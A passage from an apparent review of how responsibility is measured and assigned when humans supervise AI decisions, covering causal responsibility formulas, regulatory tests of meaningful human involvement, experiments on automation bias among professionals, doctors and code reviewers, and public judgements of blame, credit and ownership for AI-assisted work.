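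This is fairer than judging her by the result. But the formula for reasonableness divides *e* raised to the expected value of her choice by *e* raised to that of the best choice, so the score depends on the units. A choice one point worse than the best scores 0.37. If an investigator measured the same stakes in units a tenth the size, the gap would be ten points and the score almost zero. A tribunal would have to agree on the units before it could use the score.

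### How many changes away

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), had already proposed a measure for single events. They define a person's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on her. This extends the idea that a person causes an outcome if it would not have happened without her to cases where no single person made a difference. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five others would have to switch sides before one voter's choice was decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the winner's supporters has a degree of 1.

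If a strike needs one officer's approval and he gives it, his degree of responsibility is 1. If two officers review the strike and only one needs to approve, but both do, neither could have stopped it alone. If one had refused, though, the strike would have depended on the other, so each has a degree of 1/2. If both must approve and both do, either could have stopped the strike, so each has a degree of 1.

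The degrees of responsibility therefore need not add up to a fixed total. By this measure, an organisation can also dilute responsibility while appearing to add oversight. If a strike is stopped only when all ten reviewers refuse it, each reviewer has a degree of 1/10 for a strike that they all approve. People's intuitions seem to follow a similar pattern. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review, describes an experiment in which a version of this model predicted how people assign responsibility within groups better than a simple test of whether one person made the difference.

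Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*, which accounts for what the person knew. It is the person's expected degree of responsibility over all the situations they considered possible before acting. If an officer reasonably thinks there is a 10% chance that the man on his screen is a civilian, his degree of blame for approving a civilian's death is 0.1. If a file he didn't open would have raised that chance to 90%, a prosecutor could argue for 0.9, based on what the officer should have known. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, also account for what each party could be expected to know. They object that existing methods tend to blame whoever contributed most.

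The results depend on how the analyst builds the model. For example, an operator watches an air-defence battery fire at an airliner and doesn't press the abort switch, which is broken. If the analyst assumes the switch might have worked, one change, a working switch, makes the outcome depend on her, so her degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the analyst treats the fault as fixed, her degree is 0. Chockler and Halpern discuss a refinement that excludes unreasonable possibilities, but someone still has to decide which ones are unreasonable.

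### Stricter versions from 2025 and 2026

Recent work often uses a more demanding test. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) and *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), a person is responsible only if she had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did. If two officers must both refuse to prevent an outcome, neither has such a strategy, so nobody is responsible when both approve. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give each officer a responsibility of 1/2.

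The order of decisions can also affect who is responsible. Suppose one officer refuses and the other approves, so the strike goes ahead. If they decided at the same time, the officer who approved could not have been sure that refusing would stop it. If he decided second and knew of the refusal, he could have been sure, and he is responsible. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) reaches a similar view in an example of three factories that must each dump a pollutant into one of two lakes. In that example, simultaneous decisions are probably the worst arrangement for holding individuals responsible.

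*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends this kind of reasoning to systems in which chance affects the results. It also considers agents who weigh the responsibility they may incur against the rewards they expect. Human supervisors do this too. For example, a caseworker who expects to be blamed only for overruling the software has good reason to agree with it.

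### The same supervisor on both measures

Suppose one caseworker has the final word on every application, and the software recommends approval and refusal equally often.

| How she decides | Share over many cases | Degree of responsibility for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0 | 1 |
| Reverses 5% at random | 0.29 | 1 |
| Flips a coin | 1 | 1 |
| Always reverses | 0 | 1 |

Her degree is always 1, because each decision would have been different if she had chosen differently. Her share depends on how she uses that power. The reviewer in the top row, who rubber-stamps every decision, could have prevented every wrong refusal but changed nothing. Someone deciding whether to compensate an applicant might care that she could have prevented the refusal, and someone deciding whether to keep paying for the review might care that she changed nothing.

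Neither number explains why she always agrees, any more than an approval rate does.

Douer and Meyer considered the degree of responsibility but decided not to use it, because it describes a known set of actions after the event. They wanted to help designers predict a person's average contribution before a system is in use.

### Time, veto and authorship

Neither formula has a term for time. Douer and Meyer acknowledge this omission, which affects one of their more surprising results, that supervision in the loop and on the loop can give the same share. They assume the operator decides in every case, so the only difference is whether she must act to let the strike proceed or to stop it. The result no longer holds if she is asleep or has half a second to react. A hurried supervisor's share may fall because she agrees with the system more often, but it could also rise if haste makes her erratic.

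*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) takes a more promising approach for vehicles and other things that move. It measures how much one agent reduces the actions open to another. If a car hands control to its driver when only one manoeuvre can avoid a crash, such a measure could reflect how few options the car left her.

A working veto over a single output makes the human's degree of responsibility 1, but a veto that nobody uses adds nothing to Douer and Meyer's share. That seems too harsh on an attentive supervisor of an excellent system, who would step in if it failed but has never needed to.

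Neither measure accounts for authorship. An officer who drew up the target list and one who only signed it can each have a degree of 1, and a share calculated from "strike" or "no strike" ignores who shaped the plan. For texts, *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) divides the information shared by the human's input and the finished text by the total information in the text. If a text contains 1,000 bits and someone who knows the prompt would need 700 more to reconstruct it, the human contributed 30%.

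Under this kind of measure, a soundboard operator with 200 clips contributes at most about 7.6 bits each time she picks one, far less than she would by composing a sentence. But a user who pastes in a stranger's essay and asks for light editing would score very high, since the measure doesn't account for whether he wrote the input. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues more broadly that tracing contributions doesn't determine who deserves credit or who is responsible for harm.

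### Use by regulators and courts

No regulator appears to have adopted either measure, although some legal tests express similar ideas in words. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority, quotes European guidelines that treat a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies a machine's profiles "without any actual influence on the result". That is close to a human share of 0. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, from the British regulator, looks for "real human control over the end result" but gives no formula for it. *SCHUFA* relied on a finding that low scores nearly always led to refusals, which is a rough agreement rate.

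The degree of responsibility is based on a definition of cause related to the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test. Under that test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. Halpern (2014) compares the two definitions in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*.

Douer and Meyer suggest that their measures could help in legal procedures and in drafting regulation. A very low share would be a useful warning that a reviewer may be there only for show. A legal minimum share would have the same fault as a required rate of overrides, since a bank could reach a share of 0.25 by telling its officers to reverse one decision in twenty at random. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. To test for that improvement, a regulator would have to compare the decisions with and without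 the reviewer and know which were right.

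## Experiments on whether supervisors catch and correct errors

An experimenter can choose a task with known answers, slip in wrong advice and count how often people notice, whereas a regulator usually can't tell which of a bank's refusals were right. In most recent experiments of this kind, people missed many of the errors. In one of the largest, they also rejected so much good advice that they would have done better by accepting all the advice.

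### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking. First, 528 members of the public, the "applicants", added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which each received a loan, saw it triple in value and decided how much to repay. Each professional then chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had solved more sums or repaid more.

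About a third of the professionals decided without AI. The others saw grades from one of two AI systems, and the researchers told them which kind they had. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" system used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

The professionals followed both systems equally often and rated them as equally fair. They did not resist the generic system's preferences, as lawmakers expect reviewers to do. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, while those who used the generic system were biased against women and Italians. Those who used the fair system showed no gender bias but were still biased over nationality.

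Even when a system graded one applicant far above the other, though, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

| Who chose the applicant | Average repaid on a loan of 100 | Average sums solved by the person hired |
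|---|---|---|
| Professional alone | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professional with the generic system | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic system's own picks | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Professional with the fair system | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair system's own picks | 114.9 | 61.2 |

The advice did not improve the professionals' choices, which were no better than random. They overrode the system constantly, which would have reassured an inspector who looked only at how often they disagreed with it. But their overrides didn't improve the results, and the generic system still influenced enough choices to pass on its bias.

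The systems' lead may be overstated, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants on which to test them. The design also left the professionals little to contribute, since they saw nothing about an applicant that the AI lacked, except the gender and nationality that the fair system ignored. The reviewer in the Dutch regulator's example is useful because she can find out about a dentist's appointment, but the professionals in this experiment had no way to find out similar information.

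### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors have deferred more than the bankers did. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

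The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations shown to half the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who saw the unaltered recommendations, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. If the whole 14-point gap came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points in those cases. But every doctor had access to AI advice, so the results can't show whether the misled doctors would have done better without it.

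In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors answered each question before seeing the AI's answer, then read that answer and its cited sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed only 23 right answers to wrong ones.

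In 48 of the 736 decisions, a doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these. Those who thought that none of the AI's cited sources supported its wrong answer kept their own 23 times out of 25, while those who thought that at least one did kept theirs only 8 times out of 23. When the AI was right, doctors who had been wrong adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they saw support for it in the sources and 34% if they didn't.

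But the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random. A doctor who was already starting to agree with the AI's answer may have judged its sources more favorably, so we can't tell from the figures how much the citations themselves persuaded anyone.

How often supervisors seem to be misled depends on the denominator. The doctors abandoned a right answer after seeing wrong advice in 17 of 736 decisions, or about 2%. But this could happen only in the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and the advice was wrong, and the doctors abandoned the right answer in 35% of those. The 35% is the better measure of a supervisor, since it doesn't improve merely because the system is usually right.

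### Reviewing AI-written messages and code

Someone who reviews a text has to find its errors as well as decide whether to accept it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which 20 primary-care doctors edited 18 AI-written replies to patients. Four of the replies contained significant errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and seven to nine sent each faulty reply unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four. Five doctors noticed that one reply treated a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition, as a stomach bug.

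After the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance. All of them worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have made the same mistakes writing their own replies. It seems unlikely that 15 out of 20 would have missed the child's symptoms without a draft, but nobody tested this.

Programmers do similar work when they review a proposed change to a program. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues had 385 people accept or reject a revision that was sometimes wrong. Those who reviewed complex code accepted wrong revisions more often than those who reviewed simple code. Whether the revision was labeled as a human's or an AI system's made no detectable difference.

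In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, and 61.1% reported demanding more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. When still uncertain about a change, 43.9% said they would block it if AI had written it, and 19.4% said they would if a human had. But in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined AI-generated changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that most had received no review. The survey asked reviewers how they review, so it provides little evidence about changes that nobody reviewed.

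Review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, an overview of research on clinical notes, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It probably helps that garbled words stand out, especially to someone who remembers what was said. The overview adds that omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

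### Earlier reviews and what followed

Before these trials, Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) had already concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people can't oversee algorithms reliably. Green argued that policies requiring oversight can do harm by creating a false sense of security and making vendors and policymakers less accountable. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

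The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* similarly urges EU lawmakers to require tests of human oversight. It also mentions successes, including child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, so it is too strong to say that supervisors in general can't catch and correct errors.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from experiments that compared humans, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone when the human was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which adds new experiments automatically as they appear, put the average shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations in October 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to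 0.52.

This comparison is demanding because a human-AI combination can improve on the human alone and still fall short of the AI alone. It also measures overall performance, so a supervisor who catches most of a system's errors might still do worse than the system if she also rejects many of its correct answers.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most prone to automation bias. They had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft in a simulated security task, with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, not military officers, but the pattern suggests that a short course on AI, like the one the doctors in Pakistan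 had just taken, could leave people too reliant on it.

### Time to intervene

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) only partly supports the idea that hurried supervisors agree with the machine more often. Pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert moved from the right side to the wrong one after bad advice, and in 29 an expert moved the other way after good advice.

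The 7% rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but when experts accepted bad advice under pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. There were only 38 cases of accepted bad advice, so the researchers described this pattern without testing it statistically. The rate is also calculated over all 560 assessments, so it understates how often experts accepted bad advice when they could have.

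These experts had already formed an opinion when the advice arrived, but a driver who takes over from an automated car may first have to work out what is happening. In *"Take Over!"* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator five or seven seconds to take control before they reached an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds reacted sooner but generally drove worse. A quick response is therefore poor evidence that a supervisor had enough time.

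Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) examined non-emergency handovers. Twenty-six people in a simulator took between about two and 26 seconds to resume control at motorway speed. Drivers who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more. If a manufacturer set the warning time by the average driver, many others would not yet have resumed control when it ran out.

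### Authority to override

Supervisors' authority to change an output has had less direct testing than the time they have to review it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) varied how far people could change an algorithm's forecasts of students' test scores. About a third of participants chose to rely on the algorithm when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and about three quarters did when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points. In a further experiment, limits of ten, five and two points produced similar results.

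People evidently care about having some control but are not very sensitive to how much they have. An organisation could exploit this by giving reviewers too little power to correct a serious error, and the reviewers might be nearly as content with the system as if they had a full veto.

Full authority to change a system's output isn't enough to make someone a good supervisor. The bankers in the European experiment could overrule the system in every case, and the doctors could rewrite every reply, all without risking a reprimand. When Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests before their own views of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

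### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A supervisor who commits to an answer before she sees the AI's has something to compare it with, and is closer to being an author of the decision. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested the effect of answering first on 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and did not take longer over the task.

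Deciding first made these radiologists more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. Order also mattered less than one might hope in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises. Doctors received the AI system's opinion either first or second. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. Chanda's dermatologists also all answered first, and they still abandoned a third of their correct answers that the AI contradicted.

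Another advantage of the practice is that it leaves evidence. If a bank recorded its loan officer's view before showing her the score, an inspector could see how often she changed her mind and, in cases where the correct decision later became clear, whether she should have.

### Rare errors and heavy workloads

People can also stop checking an AI system's output once they have learned to trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

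Real supervisors look for errors much rarer than 12 in 40, since a system that was wrong that often would not stay in use for long. Rare errors are harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, as a baggage screener looks for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They had no automated aid, so automation bias can't explain the difference.

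The total harm can still be small when errors are rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. The researchers found 12 observations in which a pathologist's answer got worse because he adopted the AI's error. That low number is reassuring for patients, but it reflects the system's accuracy more than the pathologists' supervision. The 12 exclude any case that the pathologist would have got wrong without help, so the pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors.

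An employer has the same difficulty in judging a supervisor. If a system errs in 2% of cases, the supervisor sees about 20 errors in 1,000 files, too few to estimate precisely what share she catches. Airports address this by projecting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags. A bank could similarly slip files with known errors among its loan officer's 400 applications, if it removed them before they affected anybody.

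None of these experiments varied how many cases a person had to review per hour, so a regulator can't use them to decide where to set a caseload limit. There is better evidence on how the difficulty of checking each case affects reviewers. Complexity made the code reviewers more likely to accept wrong revisions, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports more generally that people defer more as outputs become harder to verify independently. This supports varying any caseload limit with the kind of decision.

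### Labels, explanations and training

Some design changes have helped. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 developers code to check and repair, and told half of them that an AI system had written it. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), developers did not reliably recognise AI-written code on their own. Those who knew its origin checked more and repaired it better, but had a higher workload.

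This finding is hard to reconcile with the study of 385 code reviewers, for whom the label made no detectable difference. The different tasks may explain the conflict. Developers who must repair code have to understand it, and a warning prompts them to examine it more closely, whereas someone who only has to accept or reject code can ignore the warning. The smaller study might also have overestimated the benefit.

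Explanations have helped supervisors less than their advocates hoped. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. The researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. An explanation can make a wrong answer look well founded, as the citations may have done for the dermatologists.

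Expertise in the task itself seems to protect people more. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 radiology residents, in which those with more training had about 91% lower odds of showing automation bias. The sample is too small to support such a precise figure, and the residents read descriptions rather than images. But the direction of the effect matches Dratsch's results, in which very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners, though they still failed more than half the time.

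### What the experiments leave out

Most participants in these experiments had little to lose. The European bankers and recruiters earned about €4 to €6 on average from their choices, and the doctors' replies did not go to real patients. People may check more carefully when a mistake could kill someone, and less carefully during routine work when no researcher is watching.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that much of the medical evidence also comes from written cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more encouraging result from a trial in real clinics. Doctors who had the chatbot's help wrote notes that were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't, which the researchers take as evidence that the doctors were not copying its assessments. This doesn't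 show whether the doctors noticed when the chatbot was wrong.

Several of the trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are much less capable than current models. Newer models make fewer errors, and the remaining ones are probably less obvious, so supervisors today may find it harder to catch errors than the participants did.

Experimenters know the right answer, but real organisations often do not. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of fairness in hiring, where the system's provider may use one statistical measure and the law may require a judgement that depends on context. It is hard to establish that the system misled a recruiter if nobody can say what an unbiased recruiter would have decided.

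### A supervisor less accurate than the system

As a system becomes more accurate, its supervisor is more likely to be the one who is wrong when they disagree. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 doctors on written cases. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors using conventional resources, but giving doctors access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their reasoning.

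Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, its supervisor would be right 80% of the time on her own, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 23 of every 100 cases, with the system right in 19 and the supervisor right in four. If she always overrides the system when they disagree, she will correct four errors and introduce 19. Always accepting the system's answer would neither correct nor introduce any errors, and would make her supervision nominal.

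She can do better than both only if she can tell the four cases from the 19. Trying harder at the same task with the same information is unlikely to be enough, as the European professionals found. She has a better chance if she knows something the system doesn't, for example that the debt on the applicant's file belongs to another man with the same name.

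## Experiments on how people assign blame, credit and ownership

A loan officer who disagrees with her bank's software has to consider how others will judge her if she is wrong. Researchers study such judgements by describing an accident or a text to members of the public and asking who deserves the blame or the credit. The answers help to predict how juries, customers and supervisors will react. They can't settle who is in fact responsible, since 90% of people could blame an operator for failing to stop a missile when her abort switch was broken.

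### When a driver and a car both make mistakes

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) had Americans read stories about cars with two drivers, one steering and the other ready to intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and in every story the car killed a pedestrian. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death.

In some stories the first driver was on a safe course and the second swerved into the pedestrian. Participants rated the second driver about 60 points higher than the first, and which driver was human made no reliable difference. In other stories the first driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second did nothing, so both were at fault. Participants then rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine.

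The human's presence also reduced the blame on the car and its manufacturer. Their average blame rating was 76 when a fully automated car failed to swerve, and 60 when the car made the same mistake and a human monitoring it also failed to act. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would predict this reduction.

The effect was much smaller in the best sample. When 2,000 people representative of the US population read about such crashes in realistic newspaper articles, they rated the human only 2.6 points higher than the machine, and both ratings were between 66 and 70. The articles alone don't explain the drop, because the gap was 11 points among 375 people who had read them in an earlier study. Awad and Levine's group expects juries to be too lenient with manufacturers and suggests that federal safety rules may be needed. A gap of 2.6 points is not a strong reason for such rules, though there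 may be good ones.

In these studies, how much blame the human received did not consistently depend on whether they were driving or only monitoring. Someone who agrees to supervise a car may therefore expect about as much blame for a shared mistake as someone who agrees to drive it.

### Radiologists who overrule the software

Supervisors can also make mistakes that the AI system does not. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Every version of the case described the same mistake but gave jurors different information about the AI system.

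| What the jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI system also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI system also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI system found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The jurors may have been fair to the radiologist who overruled the software. The legal question is whether she took reasonable care, and a correct warning gave her a reason to look again. But that reason is weaker if the system often raises false alarms. If 19 in 20 warnings are false, a radiologist can look carefully at the scan, reasonably dismiss the warning and still be wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI "gets everything perfect" and sympathise more with radiologists once they know it makes errors.

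Bernstein and others then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected how people judged her. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read about the same case, in which the radiologist missed bleeding that the AI system had flagged. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care when she had looked at the scan only once, after the AI system's warning, compared with 53% when she had also read it beforehand without the system's help.

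An earlier reading shows that the radiologist formed her own opinion, which may be why the jurors were more lenient. It is less clear that an earlier reading protects patients. In Fogliato's experiment with veterinary radiologists, recording an answer first made them more independent of the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad. A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk by paying for second readings that catch few additional errors.

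AJMC (2026) notes that the study can't predict the outcome of actual cases. Real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another before they decide. The study also doesn't show whether reading a scan twice would help a radiologist when the AI system had missed the problem too.

### Doctors who follow unusual advice

Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI systems that recommend unusual treatments. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this concern in an experiment with 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' responses matter because German courts rely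 heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American courts usually leave the decision to a jury.

Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

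When the system recommended the standard dose, the Americans gave the doctor an average of 5.45 for accepting the advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual dose, the averages were statistically equivalent, at 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting. Both German groups also rated the doctor lower for rejecting the standard dose than for accepting it, and rated the two choices similarly when the recommended dose was unusual.

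When the software recommends the standard dose, a doctor who rejects it departs from both the software and normal practice, giving critics two reasons to fault him. When the software recommends an unusual dose, he follows either the software or normal practice whichever he chooses. The differences were modest, and even the lowest-rated decision scored above the midpoint of the scale. But following the software was never significantly worse for the doctor than rejecting its advice.

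These reactions give supervisors a reason to agree with the machine even when they doubt it. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, warns that disagreeing has become too risky for radiologists and that patients undergo unnecessary scans and tests as a result. A caseworker in the same position might refuse an applicant she would otherwise have approved. If enough supervisors react this way, fear of blame will make their supervision nominal, although people usually defend blame as a way to keep supervisors careful.

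### Less credit but no less blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), argue that people who use text generators should get less credit for good results but as much blame as ever for bad ones. They reason that a person must put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice to deserve credit for something good, but can deserve blame for harm just by being careless. A text generator reduces the effort and skill a user needs, but doesn't make it more acceptable to publish something false without checking it.

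They expect this to produce "achievement gaps", in which useful work gets done but nobody can claim it as an achievement. People whose jobs change from writing texts to supervising the systems that write them could lose the chance to earn recognition but still be open to blame.

The argument ties credit to skill and effort of any kind, so it allows credit for selecting and checking, which also take skill. An editor deserves some credit for a good anthology even if she wrote none of the poems. Similarly, a user who spends a week testing and correcting a draft deserves more credit than one who presses a button.

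The claim about blame has a more serious limit, because carelessness deserves blame only if the person had a fair chance to be careful. A blogger can take another hour before publishing, but the loan officer with 63 seconds for each file can't. The asymmetry therefore applies better to people who choose to use a text generator than to people whose employer makes them approve its output at a fixed pace.

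Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), tested whether the public agrees. They surveyed 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore about a character named Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin either wrote the post without AI, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a personalised model trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post was either very helpful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

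The table shows how much the ratings differed from those Robin received for writing without AI. Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled the ratings for that condition.

| | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
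| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

The loss of credit with a standard model was statistically significant in all three countries, as was the additional blame in Britain. The other differences were not significant. Using AI therefore reduced Robin's credit but never clearly reduced the blame, as the argument predicts. In Britain and the United States, the personalised model restored most of the credit, perhaps because people counted the work Robin had put into the earlier writing. In China, participants did not give Robin significantly more credit for using the personalised model than for the standard one.

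However, Robin only skimmed the post in every version, so the survey can't show how much credit a careful reviewer would recover or how much blame she would avoid. Participants also gave higher ratings for blame than for credit when Robin had used no AI, although Earp and colleagues caution against comparing the two scales directly. Some of the asymmetry may reflect how people judge anyone who publishes something after only skimming it.

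### Signing a text without feeling its owner

Observers judged Robin from outside, but users also have a view of what is theirs. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked 30 people to produce four postcards from New York and publish them on a website. Each person had a different amount of influence over each postcard:

- They wrote one themselves.
- They could change up to 30 words of another, which GPT-3, an early language model, had drafted.
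- They chose one from three generated drafts.
- They received one finished draft and could change nothing.

Afterwards, participants marked on a scale from "me" to "AI" who each text should belong to and who had controlled its content. They felt much less ownership of all three generated postcards than of the one they had written. They felt more in control when they could edit than when they could only choose, but choosing from three drafts did not make them feel significantly more in control than receiving one.

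The evidence that influence over a generated text increases ownership is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Ownership did not differ significantly between editing, choosing and receiving the text, although 30 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. People who felt more in control did feel more ownership, but a ten-point shift towards "me" on control came with a shift of only about two points towards "me" on ownership.

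A soundboard operator also does much more than choose once from three drafts. She makes dozens of choices in response to another person, so she may feel that the conversation is hers even if none of the sentences are.

When the participants filled in the author's name, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for each kind of generated postcard. Most of the others signed a text they thought belonged to the AI. Some said the AI was only a tool, and one feared that friends would be offended by the lack of effort.

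In a second experiment, 96 people received finished postcards, one supposedly written by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, though an AI wrote both. This time participants chose the authors from a list, and 74% credited the AI, while 82% credited Sasha. They also felt slightly more ownership when they believed the ghostwriter was an AI.

The list probably explains much of the rise from about a fifth to about three quarters, because it reminded people that they could name the AI. The experiments also differed in other ways that may have contributed. Still, a publisher who wants honest disclosure would do better to offer a box to tick than a blank line for the author's name.

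### Delay and the feeling of control

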